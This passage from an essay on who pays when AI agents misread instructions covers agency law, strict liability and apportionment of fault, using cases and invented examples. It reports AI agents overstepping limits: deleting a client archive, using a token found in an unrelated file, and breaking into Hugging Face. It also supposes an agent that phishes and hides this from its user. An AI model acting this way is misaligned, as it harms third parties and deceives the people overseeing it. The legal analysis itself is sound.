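An instruction can also become ambiguous after someone has given it. William Gardenhire had sold some land, and a title company was collecting the buyers' payments. He told the company by letter to pass his share of each monthly payment to his former wife as child support. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining balance of $9,749.31 early, and the company sent the money to her. In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970), Judge Krucker held that the company should have contacted Gardenhire before paying a lump sum that his letter had not clearly covered. AI agents with standing instructions will face the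 same difficulty when a price, a folder or a customer list changes after the user has written the instructions.

### The archive under the same rules

Suppose the owner of the design firm had given the job to a human assistant. The assistant opens the shared archive, finds years of finished projects and knows that "clear out" might only mean moving them. Comment c requires the assistant to ask. An assistant who deletes the projects without asking acts without authority and, at least in theory, bears the loss. Section 2.02 supports the same conclusion, because an assistant who owes the owner loyalty can hardly choose the most destructive reading of a casual sentence when a harmless one is available.

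Under section 44, the owner would bear the loss if the facts were different. Suppose the duplicates were on a laptop that the assistant had never seen, the firm had a written policy of erasing projects after seven years, and everything in the archive was older than that. The assistant would have had no reason to suspect a second meaning, and the ambiguity would come from a fact that only the owner knew.

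Agency law therefore makes the instruction-giver pay only when the agent had no good reason to ask. The user-pays view needs a much broader rule. On the original facts of the archive example, agency law favours the owner, but it gives the owner no defence against the client, because an employer is generally liable for its staff's careless work even if they misunderstood an order.

### Why the rules fit software badly

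An AI agent cannot be an agent in this legal sense, because agency requires both sides to consent and software cannot consent. It has no duty to be loyal to the user or to ask what an unclear instruction means. It also owns nothing it could use to pay for a mistake, whereas Leahy's broker worked for a firm that could absorb a $5,000 loss.

This upsets a balance in the rules for people. Principals pay for misreadings that nobody could have expected the agent to notice, and agents pay for those that a question should have prevented. If software replaces the human and nothing else changes, the user pays for both. That would be harsher than anything the courts did to Leahy or Gardenhire, who both won. A fair borrowing from agency law has to put someone in the agent's place when the agent should have asked, and the developer is the obvious candidate because it decides when the agent asks. (Some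 writers would go further and make the developer answer for the agent as an employer does for an employee.)

The test of reasonableness also needs adjusting for AI agents. A human assistant may remember last week's conversation about the cluttered laptop, and a court would count that as part of the context. An AI agent may have only the instruction and a list of folders. Its reading could then be reasonable given that information but absurd to anyone who works at the firm. The cases about brokers and title companies give no guidance on whether the missing background should count against the owner, who did not supply it, or the developer, which sold an agent that acts without it.

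### Contracts that software makes

State legislatures have partly settled this question for contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did.

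The Act's drafters saw an electronic agent as a tool and the person using it as generally responsible for the results. In their view, the intention that a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. They had in mind software such as a program that reorders stock when supplies run low. They also foresaw programs that might learn and act autonomously, and left the courts room to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

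If American law governed the Davos sponsorship, then, Sebastian Heyneman could not escape it just by proving he was asleep. He could still argue that the agent's promise was not his. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, and a court might borrow the idea of apparent authority from the rules for human agents. Under section 3.03 in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission and that belief comes from something the principal did. Letting the agent write to people in his name might count as such an act, but it is more doubtful that an outsider could reasonably believe a startup founder had approved a 24,000-franc commitment.

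Section 10 of the Act fits poorly with the user-pays view. It covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who orders 1,000 items instead of 100. The shopper can cancel if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, but must give prompt notice, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract. The drafters wanted businesses to add confirmation screens, so they put the loss from such mistakes on a business that had left one out, even though the customer had entered the wrong thing.

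Geoffrey Fowler could not have used that rule to return his $31 eggs, because his own agent, not he, made the mistake in dealing with the shop. The Act leaves such errors mostly to the general law of mistake and the parties' contract. It does not settle whether a user who cannot reverse a purchase can recover the money from the developer.

### The business and the private user

"Whoever gave the instruction" may be more than one party. When a business lets customers use an agent, a customer types the request, but the business has already given the agent standing instructions and connected it to the company's systems. In the Moffatt case, the business had to compensate a customer for a wrong answer its chatbot gave to the customer's question.

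In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

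The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not treat the airline as automatically liable for the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced. A small-claims ruling on such thin evidence carries little weight elsewhere, and this one concerned a wrong answer to a clear question. Still, its central point that a business cannot avoid a customer's claim by blaming its own software applies equally to a misreading.

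We can reasonably expect more of a deployer than of a private user, because a deployer profits from the agent's work and may see thousands of its runs. It also decides which accounts the agent can reach, and it can have staff check the results or buy insurance. Fowler, a private user who wanted some eggs, had only a few days' experience with a new product.

The person who instructs an agent may control little of what it does. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the business writer Markus Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint, wanting only a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the agent emails out private information, the employee's request explains very little of what happened, and it would be strange to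 make the employee pay just because they gave the last instruction.

The owner of the design firm falls somewhere between Fowler and Air Canada. The owner runs a business and chose to open the archive to the agent, but probably has no technical staff and knows no more about how the agent behaves than any other customer.

### Ferguson's remarks on tools

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also rejects the idea that an agent is a separate actor. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he suggested that if someone told a tool to do something and it did it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?", as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. He also promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Brinsa, and said that when companies had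 claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

This gives only limited support to the view that users should pay. Ferguson was speaking about AI companies, a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. There, the developer had both built the agents and set their task. His example also assumes that the tool did what the person told it, which is what the two sides dispute after a misreading. The design firm's log would contain the words "old client files", and both sides would cite them.

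An earlier opinion of his is closer to the user-pays view. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive people. In Brinsa's summary, a provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. But that reasoning concerns customers who set out to do wrong, and the owner of the design firm was only trying to tidy up.

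The Austin remarks are not law either. Brinsa describes them as the chairman's enforcement instinct, with no rule, statute or court holding behind it. Ferguson himself wants to use existing law before asking for more. The main practical effect on companies may be record-keeping. Zweifel-Keegan expects businesses to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

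### Shielding the user

Pearson's *Whodunit?* (2026), a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes nearly the reverse of the user-pays rule. When an AI system commits a tort, the person using it would not be liable for mere negligence. The victim would have to prove recklessness, which Pearson defines as having thought of the possible harm and ignored it. The developer would be liable instead, or the company that brought the system to market if that was a different company.

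Part of the case for this is an objection to comparing users with principals. Pearson argues that to avoid liability as a principal, a user would have to foresee and be able to prevent every mistake the system might make. Even the system's developers, who have far more control over it than the user does, cannot foresee them all.

The other part is that frightened users, unable to tell which instructions were risky, would avoid any that might conceivably go wrong, including many useful ones. A developer that can see how failures cluster across all its users could block a much narrower set of instructions. This is a fair answer to the argument that liability would teach users to be careful, because people can learn the right amount of care only if they know roughly where the danger is.

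A user would lose the shield if they had expertise in AI, had already seen the same system do something similar, or deliberately chose a system that was obviously designed to be dangerous. The owner of the design firm would probably keep it, unless the agent had previously deleted too much. If the owner kept it, the client could not recover the $20,000 from the owner in negligence and would have to pursue the developer, although the client might still have a claim under its contract with the firm.

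Pearson's reasoning fits invented facts better than misread instructions. The leading examples are a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a false scandal invented by an AI system. Neither would recognise the danger without knowing something about how these systems fail. The owner could see that "old client files" was vague without knowing any of that. But the owner may well not have known that the agent would erase an archive without checking, and the developer was in a far better position to know.

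The proposal also has a large gap. Pearson suggests that a company could require every new customer to take a tutorial on the system's dangers, after which the customer would know enough to lose the shield. If so, a short video at sign-up could return most of the liability to users without making the agent any safer. The shield protects users only when someone else sues them, so it would not by itself help the owner recover the $40,000.

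### Setting the goal but not the means

An older rule protects people who order work and leave the method to someone else. If a homeowner hires a roofing firm and a worker drops a slate on the neighbour's car, the neighbour can normally claim from the firm but not from the homeowner. This is because the firm is an independent contractor, hired to provide a sound roof and left to decide how to put the slates on.

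Users of AI agents often do much the same. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to "get rid of the bad reviews", meaning that it should ask the review site to remove the fake ones. The agent instead tries to drive a reviewer away by publishing a false accusation against her. The owner set a goal, and the agent chose a harmful way to reach it. On the contractor analogy, the reviewer should seek compensation from someone other than the owner.

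The contractor analogy is weaker when the agent misreads the goal itself. At the design firm, the agent's mistake was partly about which files the owner meant, and a customer who hires a contractor has to identify the right house. The analogy also gives users little help in contract disputes. An independent contractor can have authority to make deals for a client, so the rule about the roofer would not release Heyneman from a sponsorship he had authorised.

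Even in tort, someone who hires a contractor can still be liable, either for choosing or supervising the contractor carelessly or because some duties to protect others stay with whoever first had them. Pearson discusses both as grounds for a principal's liability and thinks neither suits ordinary users, who know little about the system and seldom ask a chatbot to look after anybody. A design firm that holds its clients' files has a weaker argument against liability. If it had promised to keep them safe, it would still be bound by that promise after giving the job to a contractor, whether a person or an AI agent.

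The rule also assumes a contractor who can pay, so someone has to fill the roofing firm's role. A developer that runs the agent on its own computers is a natural fit. Developers who argue that they provide a service rather than a product make the comparison easier, because a company that performs a service to a customer's order closely resembles a contractor.

Control is the hardest part of the analogy to apply to AI agents. Courts usually treat someone who directs how work is done as an employer, and employers are liable for their workers' mistakes. A user who limits the agent to one folder, caps its spending and approves each payment directs the work more closely than most homeowners direct a roofer. Applied literally, the analogy would make users who supervise their agents more likely to be liable than users who don't. Courts could avoid this by considering how much control a person could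 have exercised, whether or not they did. Fowler, who had little more than a chat window and his own logins, would then resemble the homeowner. A business that writes an agent's standing instructions and decides which accounts it can open would look more like an employer.

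## The view that developers should pay without proof of a defect

Suppose the design firm's agent had every safeguard worth its cost. It shows a preview before deleting anything and keeps deleted files for a month. Some archives would still vanish, because now and then a user approves the preview without reading it and nobody notices until the month is up. A developer that took every worthwhile precaution has a good answer to a design defect claim, so the owner and the client would bear the loss. Supporters of strict liability think the developer should pay anyway. (The European Union's new product liability rules are strict too, but claimants there must still show a defect.)

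Suppose, with invented figures again, that the safeguards cut failures from one deletion instruction in 10,000 to one in 100,000. A million instructions would then lead to the loss of ten archives. If each loss costs the victim $60,000, the total is $600,000, or $0.60 per instruction. If a further check would cost $1 per instruction, no sensible court would blame the developer for leaving it out. Herbosch accepts that some harm is inevitable as AI systems make more decisions, because their decisions, like human ones, are imperfect. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

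Somebody has to bear the $600,000, and supporters of this view choose the developer partly because, as the defect view also holds, it is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent such losses most cheaply. It can also spread the remaining cost over all its customers, which adds only $0.60 per instruction, whereas a sudden $40,000 loss could close a small firm. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and that outsiders can hardly detect or repair faults in such opaque systems. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), researchers who compare liability rules by their effect on overall welfare tend to reach the same conclusion about developers.

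Under the defect view, a court must decide which precautions were worth taking, although the developer holds most of the evidence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such gaps in evidence systematically disadvantage claimants. Under strict liability, the developer decides which precautions are worth taking. It adds a $0.25 preview that saves $6 because paying for the misreadings would cost more. Small claims also become practical. For example, Geoffrey Fowler could submit the receipt for his eggs and the interaction log without hiring an expert witness.

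Users would still have to prove that the agent misread them, and only they know what they meant. Someone who ordered a deletion and later regretted it could claim to have meant only duplicate files. The circumstances would show that some of these claims are false, but false claims are a greater risk to a developer that has to pay even when the agent has no defect.

### How widely to release an agent

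In negligence cases, courts judge how carefully people do something but seldom whether they should do so much of it. Economists call the amount people do their "activity level". The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the difference between care and activity level in 1980.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a leading advocate of strict liability for AI, makes the same point with a car accident. If the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil expects courts to be equally narrow about AI, checking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system yet.

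The developer could earn $0.40 per instruction by offering deletion to a new group of customers, while the remaining misreadings would cost people outside the deal $0.60 per instruction. Over a million instructions, the developer would earn $400,000 and the outsiders would lose $600,000. The developer would go ahead if careful developers paid nothing, but would hold back or charge more if it had to pay for every misreading. The example depends on the victims being outsiders, because customers who knew they would bear the $0.60 risk themselves would want a lower price or refuse the feature.

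Herbosch warns, however, that a developer may release too little AI if it pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Early use may bring later benefits to society that developers cannot charge for, such as fewer road accidents once self-driving cars improve. This concern is serious for self-driving cars but weaker for an agent that tidies folders, since its customers receive most of the benefit and can pay for it.

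### Weil's proposals

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), Weil calls for legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Responsibility for conduct is more relevant when an agent misreads an instruction, and Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, an earlier bill that Weil helped design, shows one way to impose it.

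Weil illustrates the bill with a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it has done from the user. Under current law, he argues, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented the harm. There may not be one. Under the bill, they would have to prove two things:

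- The agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it.
- Neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The model's developer would then pay. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so the bill lets a court presume that the agent had the state of mind the court would infer in a human who acted the same way. The developer can rebut the presumption.

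The bill fits the phishing case better than the archive case, where the client would have to show that the owner could not reasonably have foreseen the deletion. That is plausible if this was the agent's first such mistake, but much less so if the owner had read about other firms losing their files. As misreadings become more familiar, users will find it harder to say they could not have expected one, and developers will escape liability more often.

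Weil's other proposals address larger dangers. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommended strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for catastrophes too large to insure. Weil explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that no company or plausible insurance policy could pay the damages if an AI system killed a million people. A developer of any size can pay for a lost archive, so ordinary compensation is enough to make developers take such losses into account.

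### Treating the agent as the developer's employee

Supporters could also build on existing law. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer's vicarious liability does not depend on how carefully it hired and supervised its staff. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents that act for "designers or users".

That phrase leaves open who the employer is. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would choose the person or organisation that deploys the agent. The design firm would then owe the client $20,000 and could not use this rule to recover its own $40,000 from anyone. The developer is the employer only if the agent resembles a worker from a cleaning company. If a cleaner throws away a client's drawings, both the office and the client can seek compensation from the company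 that trained the cleaner and took the fee. A developer likewise trains the agent and can change how it behaves. But the design firm also acts like an employer, because it assigns the work and gives the agent access to the folders.

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrongful. Courts would therefore need a way to decide when software has been careless, and the obvious test is whether a human who did the same thing would have been. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that this comparison will work less well as agents do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech object to the whole approach. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that computer science can deal with legal concerns about agents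 better than new rules modelled on human agents can.

An agent's everyday misreading can still be compared with a human's, because office assistants misread instructions too. An assistant who erased the shared archive without asking would have been careless, so the developer would pay. But if the assistant had no reason to suspect a second meaning, the assistant would have done nothing wrong, and the developer would owe nothing for an agent that made the same mistake. The employer rule therefore does not cover some of the blameless misreadings that led people to favor strict liability.

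### Treating the agent as a dangerous activity

The other existing rule, strict liability, makes people pay for harm they cause even if they did nothing wrong. It dates from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. Desai explains in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for any damage its escape causes. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, even when the defendant took the utmost care.

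Desai thinks the rule could cover a company that loses control of an AI system it was supposed to keep isolated. Porcaro (2026) makes a similar argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt deployers and users.

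None of this helps the design firm much. Desai acknowledges that the rule does not apply to activities in common usage, and using office software to tidy folders is very common. Weil and colleagues add that the activity must carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. One lost archive in 100,000 deletions probably does not meet that test. The employer rule fits an everyday misreading better, despite its gap. A legislature that wanted to cover blameless misreadings as well would have to write a new rule.

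### Careless users and losses the developer cannot see

Strict liability strengthens the worry that users will grow careless if they expect someone else to pay. Supporters can reply that money does not fully replace finished work, so users would still take some care. A strict rule could also make users bear the first $1,000 of each loss, like a car insurance deductible, or reduce the award when the user was careless. Herbosch thinks users should bear more responsibility as they become better able to judge the risk, as when a doctor relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate. But arguing over whether the user was careful would bring back some of the expense that strict liability was meant to avoid.

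Developers also object that they cannot tell how much a customer stands to lose. To the developer, a folder of holiday photographs and a folder containing $40,000 of finished work may look alike. A developer could predict the average loss across thousands of customers and raise its price to cover it, but people with little to lose would then subsidise those with valuable files. Parcel carriers deal with this by limiting what they pay and letting senders declare a higher value for an extra fee, and a developer could offer its customers the same choice. But the firm's client would not get to make that choice, so a limit that is fair to the owner may be unfair to the client.

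### Small developers and free models

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. In Weil's account, Frazier also doubts that judges have the technical expertise to apply such rules consistently. Weil replies that the government's limited expertise strengthens the case for liability, because liability gives companies a financial reason to use their own expertise to reduce risks. He adds that AI will still attract investment if it is as valuable as both of them believe.

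This answers the worry about innovation in general better than the worry about small firms. A large developer can pay for ten lost archives out of revenue, but a start-up may need insurance. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, says insurers are entering "uncharted territory", where foreseeability and causation are both hard to judge. Weil and colleagues also warn that many products may depend on one model and fail together. Insurers can easily cover ten unrelated losses a year, but ten thousand losses at once after a bad update could ruin a small insurer.

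The argument about spreading costs fails for developers who give their models away, because they have no price to raise. The Future of Life Institute's bill would still hold these developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release. For misreadings, it would make more sense to have the company that sells the finished agent pay, because it can spread the cost over its customers and usually decides whether the agent asks before deleting anything.

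### Whether negligence law is enough

Herbosch would keep negligence and product liability, with adjustments. One adjustment comes from medical malpractice law, where a patient can receive damages for a lost chance of getting better. Suppose the developer carelessly left out a preview, but people at the firm read such previews only one time in ten. The preview would probably not have saved the archive, so an ordinary claim might fail. With damages for the lost chance, the owner and the client would together recover a tenth of the $60,000 loss, or $6,000. The adjustment would not help them if nobody had been careless.

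The Trump administration also favours existing law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider more effective than new rules, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But she also reports that some legal experts see few precedents on who must pay when rogue agents cause harm or how careful developers have to be. Victims cannot count on existing law until courts have decided more cases.

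Other critics object that no developer can guarantee what its model will do, so it may seem unfair to charge one that took every sensible precaution. But the victim could not prevent the loss either, and the developer chose to sell the agent and earned money from it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, part of an essay critical of expanding liability, concedes that individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise perhaps should not carry all the risk. The first part complains that strict liability overrode the way contracting parties had long divided risk between themselves. That complaint is reasonable for the design firm and its supplier if the firm had a real choice of terms, but the client never agreed with the developer on how to divide risk.

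### The client's loss and the owner's loss

The case for strict liability is therefore much stronger for the client's $20,000. The client may not have known that the firm used an agent. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, observes that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk. A third party cannot press for a safer agent by taking its business elsewhere. Congress may take up this part of the problem through the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

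The market gives the owner some protection, because customers can demand compensation, change suppliers or stop using agents. Weil accepts that this works badly when harms are hard to detect or switching is expensive. The owner can also keep a backup or pay for a contract that covers lost data. A strict rule limited to third parties would leave the owner with the $40,000 loss unless the owner could prove a defect or had a claim under the contract.

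Such a rule would also need to let the design firm's owner reclaim the $20,000 from the developer if the client sued the firm instead. The client might prefer to sue the firm, which it knows and has a contract with. Without a right to reclaim the money, the owner would lose $60,000 if the client sued the firm but only $40,000 if it sued the developer.

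## The view that the loss should be divided by fault

People who would divide the loss want a court to compare how careless each side was and split the bill in that proportion. In the design firm's case, the owner wrote a vague instruction, let the agent into the shared archive and kept no backup. The developer sold an agent that could erase the archive without asking. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control over an autonomous system.

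That leaves open how a court would find the shares. Yao gives the fullest answer.

### Who did the planning

Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction according to who does the planning. In pure tool use, the person directs every step and decides what to do with each result, as with a calculator. In collaborative planning, the person and the system share the planning. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, as at Davos. Sometimes the system gives advice and the person acts on it, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In autonomous drift, the agent departs from any plan its user endorsed. The example is a companion chatbot that, without being asked, slides into encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm.

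The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans interlock, so that each intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does. Yao doesn't think current AI systems can do this. But by breaking a goal into steps and adjusting to feedback, an agent imitates it well enough that users trust it like a colleague and check its work less. On this view, a court should look for the point where the agent's steps and the user's plan diverged.

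Each kind of interaction has a counterpart in existing law:

- Ordinary product liability covers a faulty tool.
- A user who only sets a goal resembles the homeowner who hires a roofer, so the blame for a harmful method should fall mainly on the developer or deployer that left the agent free to use it.
- Drift resembles what lawyers call a frolic, as when a delivery driver takes the company van on a private trip and the employer stops being liable for the driving. The user owes nothing, and the developer answers for a design defect.
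- With bad advice, the shares depend on what the person could see. If the software presented invented cases as real ones, the developer may be liable for misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified and the lawyers skipped the check, most of the blame is theirs.

A court needs comparative fault to decide how much of the owner's $40,000 loss the developer should cover. This rule reduces a claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the blame. The contractor and frolic rules don't settle how much the developer owes, because they decide whether someone must pay an outsider for another person's wrong.

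### Four questions for the log

A single run can pass from one kind of interaction to another, so Yao would have courts classify the harmful step and not the whole incident. They would look in the interaction log for the answers to four questions. For the deleted archive, the answers might be:

1. Did a human set a goal? Yes. The owner told the agent to clear out the old client files.
2. Does a chain of ordinary steps connect that goal to the harm? Yes. The agent searched for client folders, found the finished projects and deleted them.
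3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had? Probably, since the owner had opened the archive to it. (At PocketOS the answer would be no, because the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.)
4. Did the step cross a high-risk line without confirmation? Yes. A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's ordinary environment. This one was irreversible, and it hurt the client.

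The deletion therefore counts as collaborative planning, with a means that the owner never approved and that the agent should have confirmed.

A court can't tell from the log what the owner meant by "old client files". But as with a design defect claim, it doesn't have to decide this, because the agent should have asked before permanently deleting files, whatever the owner meant.

Yao resolves the Davos case in the same way, treating the sponsorship as an unapproved means to a goal Heyneman had set. The court would ask whether the interface gave him a meaningful chance to check a large commitment before the agent made it. The developer, the deployer or the supplier of the tool may be liable if the agent could negotiate and agree to payments with no spending cap, no limits on its authority and no confirmation step. Yao gives no percentages for dividing the loss, but Heyneman would share the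 blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts or make payments.

### The Reasonable Agent standard

From these cases Yao derives a standard of care for developers, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, which consists of four duties:

- Confirmation. The agent has a confirmation step before any high-risk act, including a large payment.
- Openness about uncertainty. When someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how confident it is.
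- Checks along the way. During a long run, the agent makes sure it is still pursuing what the user wants, for instance by asking the user to renew its permissions or by stopping after a set number of actions.
- Records. Whoever controls the logging keeps a record of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can already require approval before they run certain commands. Yao objects that these checks are based on technical risk, and wants them also for acts that have legal weight, such as making a large payment or publishing an accusation.

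A judge can see whether an agent has a confirmation step without knowing any machine learning, so the standard should be easier to apply than a general test of whether the agent's output was reasonable. Its weakness is that "high-risk" is so broad. Read literally, a duty to confirm anything that affects a third party covers nearly every email an office agent sends, and the forty-check agent cost more than it saved because it asked constantly. Yao accepts that the standard still needs testing on real people, who may grow used to confirmations.

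If a user switches the checks off, Yao would let that choice increase the user's share of the fault, provided it was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. A general instruction to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that let the agent invent and send damaging claims about someone.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal for certifying agents that act through people's online accounts, divides responsibility in a similar way. The agent's provider would be responsible for acts outside the agent's authorised scope and for missing logs. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings or confirmations. The proposal does not list honest but vague instructions among the account holder's responsibilities. Under either proposal, the owner of the design firm might well bear less than the 40% that the next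 example assumes.

### Dividing the owner's $40,000

If a jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the owner 40%, the owner recovers $24,000 of the $40,000 loss and bears the other $16,000. This assumes that giving a vague instruction can count as fault and that tort law covers this kind of loss, both of which are open to dispute.

States disagree about claimants who were mostly to blame themselves. If the owner is 55% at fault, a state with a pure system still awards the developer's 45%, which is $18,000. Most states have a modified system, which gives nothing to a claimant whose share passes a cut-off. A few keep the old rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault at all defeats the claim. The law firm chart Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), last updated in June 2026, gives the number of states in each group.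 Applied to the archive, the rules produce these awards:

| Rule | States | Owner 40% at fault | Owner 50% at fault | Owner 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | 10 | $24,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Nothing above 50% | 25 | $24,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Nothing at 50% or above | 10 | $24,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Nothing for any fault | 4, plus Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 | $0 |

South Dakota, the remaining state, compensates only claimants whose negligence was slight. Michigan belongs to the group of 25 but makes an exception for economic losses, so the owner would still get $18,000 there. Florida in 2023 and Louisiana in January 2026 moved from the pure rule to the 50% cut-off, which makes it harder for careless users to recover their losses. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer also warn that some states apply these rules to negligence claims but not to product liability. On the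 same facts, the owner might therefore recover more by claiming that the agent was defective than that the developer was careless.

### Paying the client in full

The client did nothing wrong, so its claim to the $20,000 is not reduced for any fault of its own. But it must still show that whoever it sues was at fault. Someone who hires a contractor can be liable for carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor, and Gabison and Xian (2025) apply both grounds to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. The owner could be liable on both grounds, having opened an archive to an unfamiliar agent and then gone to lunch.

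If the developer and the owner are both liable, how much the client can collect from each depends on how the state treats several wrongdoers who cause one loss. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $20,000 from either. The one who paid can then recover the other's share, a right called contribution. At 60/40, the developer ends up paying $12,000 and the owner $8,000. When the owner's own loss is divided the same way, the developer bears $36,000 of the $60,000 total and the owner $24,000.

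In practice, the choice of rule mainly affects who bears the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay. Suppose the developer is a bankrupt start-up. Under joint and several liability, the owner pays the client the full $20,000 and can't recover the developer's $12,000 share. Under several liability, where each wrongdoer owes only its own share, the client gets $8,000 from the owner and loses the rest. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment sets out five versions of the rule, including compromises between these two. In one compromise, only a wrongdoer whose share passes a threshold owes the full amount. With a threshold of 50%, the client could claim $20,000 from the developer but no more than $8,000 from the owner.

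### A jury divides the blame for a crash

A jury has already divided fault between a person and the company whose system was acting for him. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the claimants' main criticisms of the design were that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

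McGee had admitted he was wrong to be distracted and had settled with the claimants separately, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla still had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Engadget's *A judge ruled Tesla still has to pay $243 million* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict, though an appeal could still change it.

The victims were in the same position as the design firm's client, and the developer had to pay them even though the user bore most of the blame. The owner's position is closer to McGee's. Marquette Law School points out that a driver who was 67% at fault and sued Tesla would collect nothing in most states. The comparison is slightly inexact, because McGee was supposed to watch the road the whole time, whereas people use office agents so that they don't have to watch.

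### Why the percentages are hard to predict

No formula converts a vague instruction and a missing preview into a 40 percent share of fault for the owner. Another jury might set the owner's share at 20 or 55 percent on the same evidence, and in most states an owner who is 55 percent at fault recovers nothing.

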